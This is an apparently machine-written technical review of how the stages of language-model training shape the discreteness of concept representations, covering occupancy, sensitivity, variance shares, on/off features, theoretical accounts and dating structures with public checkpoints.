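# How pretraining, mid-training and post-training affect the discreteness of concept representations in language models

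## What discreteness means, and the stages of training

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It represents a concept, such as the day of the week or the tense of a verb, as a pattern of numbers. Discreteness is the degree to which the model represents the concept's values as separate states rather than as points on a continuum. The distinction matters in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, because researchers often steer a model by changing these numbers. If Monday and Tuesday lie on a continuum, the pattern halfway between them should mean something, perhaps Monday night, but if they are separate states, it may be a pattern that no text produces in the model.

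Developers train a model in several stages, each with its own data and often its own objective. Separation between states could arise in any stage, and later stages could increase or reduce it.

### From text to activations

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) reports a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens for most of the team's six open models. The model assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer. The K2 Team's 32-billion-parameter model has 64 layers and 5,120 numbers in each activation, so each activation is a point in a 5,120-dimensional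 space. After the last layer, the model turns the latest token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

In this line of research, a concept is a property of text that a person can name and that can take different values. The day of the week has seven values, grammatical number in English has two, and sentiment has as many as one chooses to distinguish. Activations are points in a continuous space, so they could represent any of these concepts in a graded way. Whether a representation is discrete depends on where the activations cluster and how later layers process points between the clusters.

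### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The model starts with random weights (the adjustable numbers of the network) and learns to predict the next token in very large amounts of text. For each position, the training program computes −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and adjusts the weights to lower the average. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) pretrained their models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Web pages supplied 76% of the text and academic PDFs 14%, and most of the rest was code and mathematics.

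Mid-training is a shorter stage after pretraining that keeps the next-token objective but switches to selected text, usually with a falling learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, describe a series of phases in which developers refine the data, adapt the learning-rate schedule and lengthen the context, the amount of text the model can take in at once. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. Ettinger and colleagues count context extension as a separate stage, while the K2 Team counts it as part of mid-training.

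Two features of mid-training make it hard to tell what it does to a representation. First, several things change at once. In the K2 Team's largest model, the data shifts towards reasoning, code and long documents, the learning rate falls to a tenth of its peak, and the context grows from 8,000 tokens to 512,000. Any of these could cause a difference between the activations before and after. Second, the mid-training data already resembles post-training data. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction examples and written-out reasoning into their mid-training mix, so the base model (the model before post-training) has already been trained on instructions.

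Post-training covers all later stages and produces an instruct model. Here the training objective changes too. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the preferred of two answers to the same request. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and a program checks them, for instance by running code the model wrote. The updates then make successful answers more likely. Safety training, which includes teaching the model to refuse harmful requests, mostly uses the same methods with different data.

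Developers run the post-training stages in different orders. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) run RLVR before DPO in *Apertus 1.5*, while Ettinger and colleagues run RLVR after DPO. The K2 Team trains five separate experts by reinforcement learning, merges their weights and finishes with supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | Pretraining | Further next-token training | Post-training, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
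| Olmo 3 Think 7B (Ettinger and colleagues) | 5.9 trillion tokens | 100 billion tokens of mid-training, then 50 billion for long context | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| Apertus 1.5 8B (Xu and colleagues) | 15 trillion tokens | about 4 trillion tokens, with images and audio | SFT, long-context SFT, RLVR, DPO, alignment with a published charter |
| K2-Horizon 375B (K2 Team) | 15.1 trillion tokens | about 1.9 trillion tokens in four phases | reinforcement learning in five domains, merging, SFT |

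"After DPO" thus means something different in OLMo 3 and in Apertus 1.5. To tell the stages apart, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. *Represented but misread* (2026) names three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage of post-training: OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5. OLMo 3 also has a version that goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning without SFT, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

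These objectives score only the model's output tokens, not its activations. If the activations fall into separate groups, that is a by-product of learning to produce the right output.

### Four senses of discreteness

Occupancy is the sense closest to the everyday word. A concept is discrete in this sense if real activations gather in clusters and leave the space between them nearly empty. To test it for two values of a concept, one can compute the average activation for each value, m₁ and m₂, and place every activation x from natural text on the line that joins them:

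t = (x − m₁) · (m₂ − m₁) / ‖m₂ − m₁‖²

Let t be an activation's position along the line between the average activations for two values of a concept, with t = 0 at one average and t = 1 at the other. If hardly any activations have t between 0.4 and 0.6, the middle of the line is nearly empty.

Sensitivity concerns the layers that come afterwards. Small changes to an activation may matter little near real activations and a great deal at the boundaries between them. A region in which changes barely affect the output is an activation plateau, also called a stable region. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, take the activations A and B that two prompts produce after the first layer, replace A with a mixture of the two, and measure how far the model's final activation moves:

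d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

F stands for all the remaining layers, and α runs from 0 to 1. If d grows linearly with α, the path from A to B crosses no boundary. A curve that stays flat, jumps and goes flat again indicates two plateaus. Another method, which needs no path, is to compute the derivative of a later activation with respect to an earlier one. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, did this for the days of the week and used web text to test occupancy separately. They caution that low sensitivity may not reliably mark where real activations lie.

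The between-category share is a statistic about spread. It is the fraction of all variance in activations that lies between the averages of categories. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, sorts activations by the token that comes next, groups those tokens into categories, and splits the total variance exactly into three parts:

total = (spread within each token) + (spread of token averages within a category) + Σₖ Nₖ‖mₖ − μ‖²

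In the last term, Nₖ is the number of activations in category k, mₖ is their average, and μ is the average of all activations. The share is that term divided by the total.

The fourth sense, on/off features, concerns single directions in activation space. A concept is discrete in this sense if it has a direction that is either active or silent, with little information in how strongly it is active. Researchers look for such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The test is to throw the strengths away. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, replace every positive strength with 1 and rebuild the vector from what remains:

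x̂ = W · Binarise(z) + b

where z lists the strengths of the active directions and W holds the directions themselves. If strength carried nothing, the rebuilt vector would be as good as before. In SmolLM2-135M, a small base model, it was worse: the model predicted text less well with the binary version in place than with the ordinary one. Quirke and colleagues also found that the binary dictionaries contained more directions that were active almost everywhere, one of them on more than half of all tokens, and that these were hard to interpret. They suspect that the information once held in weak activations had moved there.

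*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports no significant difference in reconstruction between its binary code and the ordinary methods it was compared with. This does not quite contradict Quirke and colleagues, because the training objective differs. The result is also weak evidence that concepts are on or off, because a set of on/off units can represent a graded quantity, just as binary digits can represent a number.

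A related test shows that a node can be discrete without being on/off. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes inserting a step function at every node of a network in which most weights are zero, so that each node can take only two values. The test measures how much worse the network then does its task. Some nodes did not seem to fit this treatment. One that counts brackets is discrete but has three values, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list. Other nodes have values that grow as the text goes on.

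### How the measures disagree

Categories can account for a high share of the variance in activations even when there is no gap between them. Suppose a concept has two values and activations vary along a single direction. If the activations form two equal clusters centered at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, the variance is 1 between the clusters and 0.04 within them, so the between-category share is 1/1.04, or 0.96. If the activations are instead spread evenly from −1 to +1 and divided into two categories at zero, the categories have means of −0.5 and +0.5. The variance between them is then 0.25 out of a total of 0.33, so the share is still 0.75.

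A low share does not rule out a gap either. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and a concept may use only one of them. If the two tight clusters also vary in 100 other directions, with a variance of 0.2 in each, the share drops to 0.05, but the gap between the clusters is as empty as before.

| Where the activations lie | Between-category share | Activations in the middle fifth between the two averages |
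|---|---|---|
| Two clusters at −1 and +1, standard deviation 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.003% |
| Even spread from −1 to +1, cut at zero | 0.75 | 10% |
| One bell curve, cut at its centre | 0.64 | 13% |
| The two clusters, plus 100 unrelated directions | 0.05 | 0.003% |

Real models look more like the last row than the first, at least in their totals. Across 14 pretrained models of the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, Abrahao found between-category shares of 4 to 12%, apart from one outlier at 28%. Most of the variance (79 to 91%, excluding the outlier) came from the context in which a token appears. These figures don't show whether there are gaps, but Abrahao also ran a control that bears directly on that question. He generated clouds of random points with the same overall variances as the activations but no linguistic structure, then ran a clustering algorithm on them. The clusters in real activations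 were only 1.1 to 1.75 times as clearly separated as those in the random clouds. Abrahao calls the comparison deliberately strict, but it does mean that finding groups with an algorithm is poor evidence that they exist.

Sensitivity can differ from the way activations are distributed. If activations are spread evenly, as before, and a later layer computes 1/(1 + e^(−10x)) from the position x, moving an activation from −1 to −0.5 changes the result by 0.007, while moving it the same distance from −0.25 to +0.25 changes it by 0.85. The layer's output has two plateaus with a sharp boundary between them, even though activations fill the whole line, including the boundary. Conversely, if activations form two tight clusters and a later layer responds in proportion to x, there is a gap in occupancy but no plateau.

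An on/off feature may also carry graded information. Suppose a direction has a strength of 0 on half of all tokens and strengths spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 on the rest. This leaves a clean gap between 0 and 0.5. But replacing every active strength with their average, 1, removes a seventh of the variance, and any information in that seventh is graded.

### Tokens, probes and sudden learning

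Text reaches a model in discrete pieces, and this alone produces clusters. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) reports, for each token, the fraction of its nearest neighbours in activation space that are the same word. This fraction stays close to 1 in early and middle layers. In the last layers it falls, to around 0.2 to 0.4 for the texts with the most varied vocabulary. Seven clusters for seven weekdays in an early layer may therefore reflect only the seven different words. Synonyms and paraphrases help to separate the effect of the word from the effect of the concept, and so does removing the weekday names from the output before measuring, as Gupta and colleagues did.

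Developers also decide before training begins whether to represent inputs as discrete tokens. Xu and colleagues convert images and sound into discrete codes, 131,072 of them for images, so that the model can process a picture as a sequence of tokens, as it does a sentence. Other developers feed in pictures as continuous vectors. In both designs the activations are vectors of real numbers, and how they cluster is a separate question.

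A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to activations to read off a concept. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information and that a flat boundary can divide it, which is less than any of the four senses of discreteness requires. Even so, people often treat high accuracy as evidence that the model represents the concept in a clear-cut way. In the examples above, a probe that checks whether x is greater than zero is more accurate in the continuous case. It is always right on the even spread, but it errs about three times in ten million on the two clusters because their tails extend slightly past zero.

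Discreteness is separation in representation space, and structures that appear abruptly during training sometimes lack it. Words such as "emergence" and "phase transition" can obscure this distinction. In Abrahao's measurements on checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, the between-category share of variance rises sharply between training steps 32 and 64, almost at the start of pretraining. Its highest value within the first thousand steps is only 0.15 to 0.21, so about four fifths of the variance still lies inside the categories. Conversely, two clusters could drift apart gradually over a trillion tokens and end with no points between them.

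### Near-discrete behaviour from continuous parts

Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, argues that a network made of real-valued numbers and smooth functions can hold nearly discrete states, and that such states are useful for processing language. She starts from the non-linear functions between the network's linear operations. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), has a slope of 0.25 at x = 0, so small differences in input near that point still change the output. From x = 5 upward, the slope is below 0.007 and the output stays very close to 1. Training can push the inputs into either range.

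The sigmoid is a convenient example, but it doesn't describe current models well. The K2 Team's networks use a function called SwiGLU in their feed-forward layers, and its gate flattens out on only one side. Strongly negative inputs give almost no output, while the output for positive inputs keeps growing. That favours features with a definite "off" and a graded "on", which fits what Quirke and colleagues found. Attention weights, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones, do saturate at both ends because they lie between 0 and 1.

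The other half of Boleda's argument is about language. Some distinctions are discrete, such as the choice between "is" and "are", while others are gradual, such as the difference between "fast" and "swift". Even agreement is not always clear-cut, as in "a group of students is/are crossing the street". She expects networks to be nearly discrete where language is, chiefly in grammar, and collects evidence for this. In one older translation system, changing a single neuron switched a French verb from past to present tense. In BERT, an early transformer, one attention head links possessive words such as "its" to their nouns. She also reports contrary evidence that about 90% of attention heads in GPT-2 small respond to several unrelated things.

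For Boleda, near-discreteness means that a small part of the network is causally involved in handling a single piece of linguistic information in a way people can interpret. This definition differs from all four senses and is mainly about location. A single neuron could control tense and still pass smoothly through every value between past and present. Boleda concedes that the definition is fuzzy, and her examples are best read as showing that the architecture allows separate states and that training sometimes produces them.

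Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, doubts the larger assumption that everything a model knows consists of separable features that could be listed. He distinguishes the weak claim that networks represent some or many features as directions in activation space from the strong claim that they represent nearly all features this way. He regards the weak claim as well supported, but the strong claim does not follow from it, however many directions researchers find.

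He argues in part that the list has no natural end. It is unclear, for example, whether "dog" is one concept or a bundle of breeds. A model might represent coloured shapes with six features, three for colour and three for shape. A sparse autoencoder with spare capacity could then learn nine directions, one for each combination of colour and shape. These would look like crisp categories, but the crispness would come from the autoencoder. Smith mentions a similar risk when activations form tight clusters, since a dictionary may use several entries for a common cluster to reduce its error.

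His other argument, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can know something tacitly. A chess program may prefer a move because of the result of a search 200 moves deep, with no internal variable that records the reason. Animals pursue reproductive success through many separate behaviours and need no representation of the goal. If a language model knows something in this way, there may be no single activation to examine for clusters, plateaus or on/off directions.

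## Theory: why learning to predict text could produce categories

A theory of discreteness has to explain how training a model to output accurate probabilities shapes its activations. Some theorists assume categories and conclude that training makes a network most sensitive at the boundaries between them. Others use the statistics of text to derive the shapes that activations form, many of which are continuous.

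### Stretching at category boundaries

When a synthetic speech sound varies in even steps from "ba" to "da", listeners hear an abrupt switch. They also find it easier to tell two neighbouring sounds apart if the sounds lie on opposite sides of the switch. Psychologists call this categorical perception. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2020), in *Categorical Perception*, argue that any network that learns to classify efficiently should show the same effect. They assume that the network's activity is noisy. Noise does most harm near a boundary, where a small error changes the category, so the network should represent inputs there more precisely. In a network with many neurons, the information about the category that noise destroys is approximately

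½ ∫ [F_cat(x) / F_code(x)] p(x) dx

Here x is a position along a relevant dimension of the input, and p(x) is the density of inputs there. F_cat measures how fast the category probabilities change with x, and F_code measures how fast the network's activity changes with x, relative to its noise. A network cannot represent every position precisely, so it loses least by making F_code large where F_cat is large.

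To test this, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained a small network on handwritten digits and generated a series of images that morph from a 4 into a 9. Before training, the activations of neighbouring images were about equally far apart throughout the series. After training, the distance peaked where the network switched from 4 to 9, and the peak was higher in the deeper layer. In a network trained on photographs of cats and dogs, the last hidden layer separated neighbouring images only if they were on opposite sides of the boundary between cat and dog. The early layers responded to visible changes such as a tongue sticking out.

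These experiments concern sensitivity, but stretching also affects occupancy. If inputs lie evenly along x and a layer stretches the region around the boundary to four times its length, activations there become a quarter as dense. Stretching over many layers could therefore leave the middle nearly empty, even if the inputs have no gap.

This argument carries over only partly to language models. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, show that minimising the average of −log p maximises the information that activations hold about the category. Pretraining uses the same loss, with the next token as the category. The argument's other assumptions fit language models less well. It assumes noisy activations, but a language model's activations contain no noise unless developers add some during training. The formula also requires a feature space with few dimensions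 compared with the number of neurons. Finally, the argument gives no reason to expect training to erase all differences within a category, as happens in neural collapse, where each class shrinks to a point. A language model needs many of those differences to predict later tokens.

### Fisher information for a two-way choice

F_cat and F_code are both forms of Fisher information, which measures how quickly a probability distribution changes as x changes. For a choice among outcomes y,

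F(x) = Σ_y p′(y|x)² / p(y|x)

where p′ is the derivative with respect to x. Now let there be two outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−kx)). The boundary is at x = 0, and k sets how steeply the probability rises there. The derivative of p is kp(1 − p), and that of 1 − p is the same with a minus sign, so

F = p′²/p + p′²/(1 − p) = p′²/(p(1 − p)) = k²p(1 − p)

This is largest when p is one half, which puts the peak on the boundary, with a height of k²/4.

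| | k = 2 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| F at the boundary, x = 0 | 1 | 25 |
| F at x = 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.3 | 38 |
| Share of all distinguishable distance that lies within 0.5 of the boundary | 31% | 90% |

Distinguishable distance, in the last row, is the integral of √F along the line. Over the whole line it equals π for every k, so a steeper curve concentrates the distance around the boundary without increasing the total.

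Greater confidence alone can therefore make a graded variable look step-like at the output, even if activations lie along it as evenly as before.

The peak does not always fall exactly on the boundary. For any log-odds L(x) = log(p/(1 − p)), Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal derive F = p(1 − p)L′(x)², which reduces to the formula above when L = kx. If the slope of L varies, the peak moves. For example, with two bell-shaped categories of unequal width, it shifts towards the wider one, usually slightly.

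In a language model, k depends partly on the output weights. Each token has an output vector w, and if we ignore the final normalisation, the log-odds between two tokens are (w₁ − w₂) · h, where h is the final activation. Moving h one unit in the direction of w₁ − w₂ raises the log-odds by the length of w₁ − w₂, so this length acts as k. Training can increase it without changing any activations.

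*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) extends the measure to earlier layers by multiplying the output's Fisher matrix, on both sides, by the derivative of the final activation with respect to the earlier one. It argues that next-token training induces this geometry, and reports that the training language determined which geometry transformers and two kinds of recurrent network learned. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that two activations count as close under this kind of measure if they yield nearly the same token probabilities, however far apart they are in activation space. Two well-separated clusters could therefore count as one state.

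### Activations as log-probabilities of hidden concepts

A more direct argument for categories comes from Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*. They treat text as the product of hidden variables such as tense, topic and sentiment, each with a finite set of values. The posterior of a value is its probability given the text so far. Their theorem states that the final activation f(x) for a context x is close to a linear mixture of the logarithms of these posteriors:

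f(x) ≈ A · [log p(z₁|x); …; log p(z_ℓ|x)] + b

where the z's are the hidden variables, A is a matrix and b a constant vector. The logarithms come from the output step, where the log-odds between two tokens are already linear in the final activation. The theorem extends this from tokens to concepts, which takes several assumptions:

- The hidden variables are discrete, and once their values are fixed, the context gives no further information about the next token.
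- The model predicts optimally.
- The output vectors differ in enough directions to span the activation space.
- The context leaves almost no uncertainty about any hidden variable.
- The probabilities of the hidden variables differ little from one next token to another.

Liu and colleagues defend the last assumption by arguing that a single token carries information about only a few concepts. The assumption seems hard to defend for grammatical number, because "is" and "are" indicate opposite values. Grammar is also where one would most expect to find categories.

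Log-posteriors are continuous, even for a concept with two values. The log-odds are 0 at a probability of 50%, 2.2 at 90%, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%, so going from 99% to 99.9% moves the activation as far as going from 50% to 91%. The theorem therefore predicts a line without end points, with ambiguous texts in the middle and clearer texts farther out. If few activations are in the middle, that is because the context nearly always determines the concept, which the theorem assumes. The theorem also assumes that concepts are discrete, so it is not evidence that they are.

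The experiments support the method more than the theorem. On models from the Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, the extracted features correlated at about 0.70 to 0.80 with estimates from supervised classifiers, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. But the argument for treating those classifiers as estimates of log-posteriors depends on the same theorem. In a comparison on 113 classification datasets with few training examples, the method's advantage over sparse autoencoders was not statistically significant.

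### Belief states

The main rival account also starts from hidden variables but does not assume that the context settles them. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. Such a process moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens can do no better than keep a probability for each hidden state. This list of probabilities, η, is the belief state, and each new token x updates it:

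η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. For one such process, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle, and a linear map recovered it from the transformer's 64-dimensional activations. A second process allows only 36 distinct beliefs, and a linear map recovered their arrangement only from the activations of all layers combined. Next-token training can therefore fill the space between certainties densely or leave it almost empty, depending on which beliefs the data make possible. In both cases, the intermediate points represent uncertainty between states.

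The evidence now extends to large pretrained models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six of these models 20,000-token sequences generated by 40 hidden Markov models, each with an alphabet of two or three letters. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.83 to 0.99. Replacing the belief part of an activation with an unrelated belief made the predictions much worse, so the models use this information. These sequences are still very different from prose, however. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which searches large pretrained models for belief geometry, warns that a triangle can also appear without any mixture of beliefs, when several dictionary features cover different parts of one contextual variable.

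Belief-state representations are linear in the probabilities, while the representations in Liu and colleagues' theorem are linear in the logarithms of the probabilities. The two scales are nearly proportional between 20% and 80% but diverge near certainty. On the probability scale, 99% and 99.9% are almost the same point, so contexts that leave little uncertainty form tight clusters at the corners of the probability space. On the logarithmic scale, these contexts spread out. The same texts could therefore look more or less discrete depending on which account is right for a given layer.

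### Circles and maps from word statistics

A belief state describes uncertainty about a concept's value. How the values themselves are arranged, with Monday next to Tuesday for instance, is a separate question. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the arrangement from how often words occur near each other. In Wikipedia, how often two months co-occur depends mainly on the interval between them. Simple word-embedding models, which give each word one fixed vector, learn the main patterns (the leading eigenvectors) of the co-occurrence table. When the table depends only on distance around a cycle, those patterns are sines and cosines. Up to a constant factor, a month at position x, running from −1 to 1 over the year, gets the coordinates

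(a₁ cos πx, a₁ sin πx, a₂ cos 2πx, a₂ sin 2πx, …), with aₙ = √(2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ sets how slowly co-occurrence falls with distance. The first pair of coordinates is the largest and draws a circle. For historical years, which do not repeat, the same reasoning gives an open curve. Karkada and colleagues found matching shapes in large language models.

The circle survives even when all co-occurrences between months are removed from the table. Words such as "ski" and "beach" are also associated with seasons, and their co-occurrence with the months is enough to restore the order. On this theory, the space between two months is meaningful, and other seasonal words can occupy it. But the theory predicts only a position for each word, not whether the activations of "January" in different sentences ever drift towards February.

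In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) obtained both circles and clusters from purely binary data. They trained a small network to compress lists showing which of 10,000 words appear in a passage. Related words formed clear clusters when the network had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In a smaller experiment with 12 features, the circular structure disappeared once each feature could have its own dimension.

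They distinguish presence-coding features, which record whether something is there, from value-coding features, which record a quantity. In their compressed word lists, a point between December and January means that both words appear. When they trained a network to judge the relative position of US cities, it learned coordinates, and a point between two cities represented a place on the map.

A circular arrangement of representations is therefore poor evidence that the underlying variable is continuous. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) found such an arrangement for a hidden variable with exactly eight values. Jerpelea had a language model write ordinary text while he steered it with one of eight unrelated features at a time, switching only between neighbours on a ring. A small transformer trained on this text arranged its average representations of the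 eight states in ring order. On tokens before the first switch, where no earlier state could have an influence, the best-fitting circle in the true order explained 38% of the variance among the averages, more than a circle in any of the other 2,519 possible orders.

### Predictions for each training stage

These theories concern classification and next-token prediction, so the following are predictions, and they become more speculative with each stage.

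Models learn pairwise word statistics before more complex ones, according to work that Karkada and colleagues cite, so circles and clusters of related words should appear early in pretraining. Belief states should follow gradually, as they did in the small transformers that Shai and colleagues studied. As the model becomes more confident, its sensitivity should concentrate at the boundaries between categories. Representations midway between categories should become rare only for concepts that text seldom leaves ambiguous.

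Mid-training still trains the model to predict text, so the theories apply directly, and the relevant change is the new data. If code and worked solutions make it clear sooner than web text does whether a concept applies, activations on that material should lie closer to the extremes. The theories give no reason to expect the same change on ordinary web text. They also don't include a learning rate, so they make no prediction about the effect of lowering it.

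Supervised fine-tuning also minimises −log p, but usually with one example answer per request. This should make the model more confident and sharpen the edges of activation plateaus, whether or not occupancy changes. DPO and RLVR train the model to favour some answers over others rather than to fit the distribution of a text corpus, so the derivations no longer hold. Both might still steepen the output by concentrating probability on the favoured answers.

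Safety training comes closest to the classification tasks of Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, since the model learns to refuse some requests and answer others. Their theory predicts that this training stretches the representation between harmful and harmless requests, most strongly in late layers and for borderline cases. Researchers could test this by comparing a model's activations on the same borderline requests before and after safety training. If the training only raised confidence at the output, sensitivity should rise but the activations should stay where they were. If it stretched the representation, the activations for borderline requests should also move apart.

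## How saved checkpoints are used to date a structure

To test such predictions, researchers run the same measurement on successive checkpoints of one model and look for the first one where the structure appears. The date can be no more precise than the gap between checkpoints, and developers differ in how often they save checkpoints and which training stages they publish them from.

### Public collections of checkpoints

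The research group EleutherAI built the Pythia models for this kind of work (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Pythia*, 2023). The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The group trained each size once on a standard text collection and once on the same collection without near-duplicates. A step is one update of the weights, computed from one batch of text. The group saved the starting weights, then the weights at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and at every thousandth step up to 143,000, for a total of 154 checkpoints per model.

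Pythia's checkpoints cover only pretraining. Models of all sizes were trained on their text in the same order, and anyone can reconstruct the batches, so a researcher can look up what text a model was trained on between two checkpoints. A researcher can also resume training from a checkpoint on different text. Biderman and colleagues did this for the last 7% and the last 21% of training, making most pronouns feminine, and gender bias fell on a targeted benchmark. Such an experiment gives more evidence about the cause of a structure than a date does.

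The Allen Institute for AI develops the OLMo series. *OLMo* (2024) lists more than 500 checkpoints for the first generation, 1,000 steps apart. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, released thousands more for the second generation, including some from mid-training. They post-trained the models with Tülu 3, the institute's own recipe, which runs SFT, DPO and RLVR on a finished base model. Ettinger and colleagues released all intermediate checkpoints of OLMo 3, including those from long-context training.

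Apertus, a Swiss public project, covers a similar range in two releases. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) published intermediate pretraining checkpoints in *Apertus*, and Xu and colleagues trained those models further to make Apertus 1.5. A researcher can therefore follow one set of weights from early pretraining to preference optimisation, although the later training adds images and audio to the data.

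### From a measurement to a date

The measure has to work at every checkpoint, including very early ones. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) followed social bias through more than 780 checkpoints in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*. During pretraining, the smaller OLMo 2 models strongly preferred particular answer letters on a multiple-choice test, and their bias scores on it stayed near zero. Yet the same models favoured stereotyped sentences when the researchers compared sentence probabilities. The multiple-choice test would have dated the bias much too late.

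The texts, token positions and layers must also be the same at each checkpoint. Otherwise a change in the texts can look like a change in the model.

Checkpoints at doubling intervals suit the start of training, when the model changes fastest, and evenly spaced checkpoints suit the rest. The main training run of OLMo 2 1B has only six public checkpoints before step 30,000, but the developers also released a second run from the same starting weights, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to about step 37,000. Yahia and colleagues found that the model's bias in this second run had begun to follow word co-occurrence in the training text by step 2,000.

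Training changes what each direction in activation space represents, so a probe fitted at step 1,000 may fail at step 100,000 even if the model still represents the concept. Most researchers refit the probe or dictionary at every checkpoint. Refitting makes the scores comparable but does not show that a direction found early is the same one found later. Researchers can instead align the checkpoints by fitting a map between them or by training a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for several checkpoints at once.

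Controls show how much of a result depends on training. The simplest is the untrained model at step 0, whose random weights still preserve information about which words were in the input. A classifier given only the words, without activations, measures how well the wording alone predicts the label. For clusters, random points with matching variances serve the same purpose, as in Abrahao's comparison.

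The result should be an interval from the last checkpoint that fails the criterion to the first that meets it. Researchers should set the criterion in advance and report how far the interval moves under a stricter one.

### A worked example

Take the sharp rise in between-category share that Abrahao measured in Pythia between steps 32 and 64. Each step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, so

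32 × 2,097,152 = 67,108,864 and 64 × 2,097,152 = 134,217,728

The rise therefore falls between 67 and 134 million tokens, or 0.02% to 0.045% of the way through pretraining. If checkpoints were saved only every 1,000 steps, a researcher would see a low value at step 0 and a higher one at step 1,000, after 2.1 billion tokens. The interval would be 31 times as wide, and the researcher could not tell a sharp rise from a slow one.

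Evenly spaced checkpoints are good enough for dating changes later in training. Biderman and colleagues found that in Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy on some tasks began to depend on how often the relevant terms occur in the training data. This happened after about 65,000 steps, or 45% of training, so a gap of 1,000 steps between checkpoints makes the date uncertain by only 1.5%.

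Step numbers cannot be compared directly between models, because a thousand steps cover 2.1 billion tokens in Pythia, 4.2 billion in OLMo 2 7B and 8.4 billion in OLMo 2 13B.

### When probe accuracy stops changing

Many studies date a concept by the accuracy of a linear probe. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, applied this method to 37 early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, which cover about 76 billion tokens of pretraining. He built sets of paired sentences that differ in one respect, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", and fitted a new probe at every layer and checkpoint. He dated a concept's onset to the first checkpoint at which accuracy, averaged over the 16 layers, reached 0.70.

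| What differs within a pair | Accuracy from the words alone | Onset | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One morally loaded word | 0.86 | step 1,000 | 0.96 |
| One positive or negative adjective | 0.80 | step 2,000 | 0.98 |
| Mild words whose moral sense depends on context | 0.63 | step 5,000 | 0.77 |
| Grammatical correctness | 0.59 | step 6,000 | 0.77 |

The onsets follow the order of the second column, with earlier onsets where the sentences are easier to tell apart by their words. The table is therefore weak evidence that the model learns moral words before grammar. The onsets also depend on the threshold, and at 0.80 the last two rows would have none.

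Reblitz-Richardson found better evidence with the sentences in the third row, which include lying to protect a brother and lying to humiliate him. He trained the probe on three sentence patterns and tested it on a fourth that shared almost no contrasting words with them. In the final model, the probe reached an accuracy of 0.85 on the fourth pattern, while a classifier that saw only the words reached 0.60. On the early checkpoints, the probe's accuracy on this test passed 0.60 by step 2,000 and 0.70 by step 3,000, and levelled off near 0.82 around step 9,000. The onset of the same concept is therefore at step 2,000, 3,000 or 5,000, depending on the test and the threshold.

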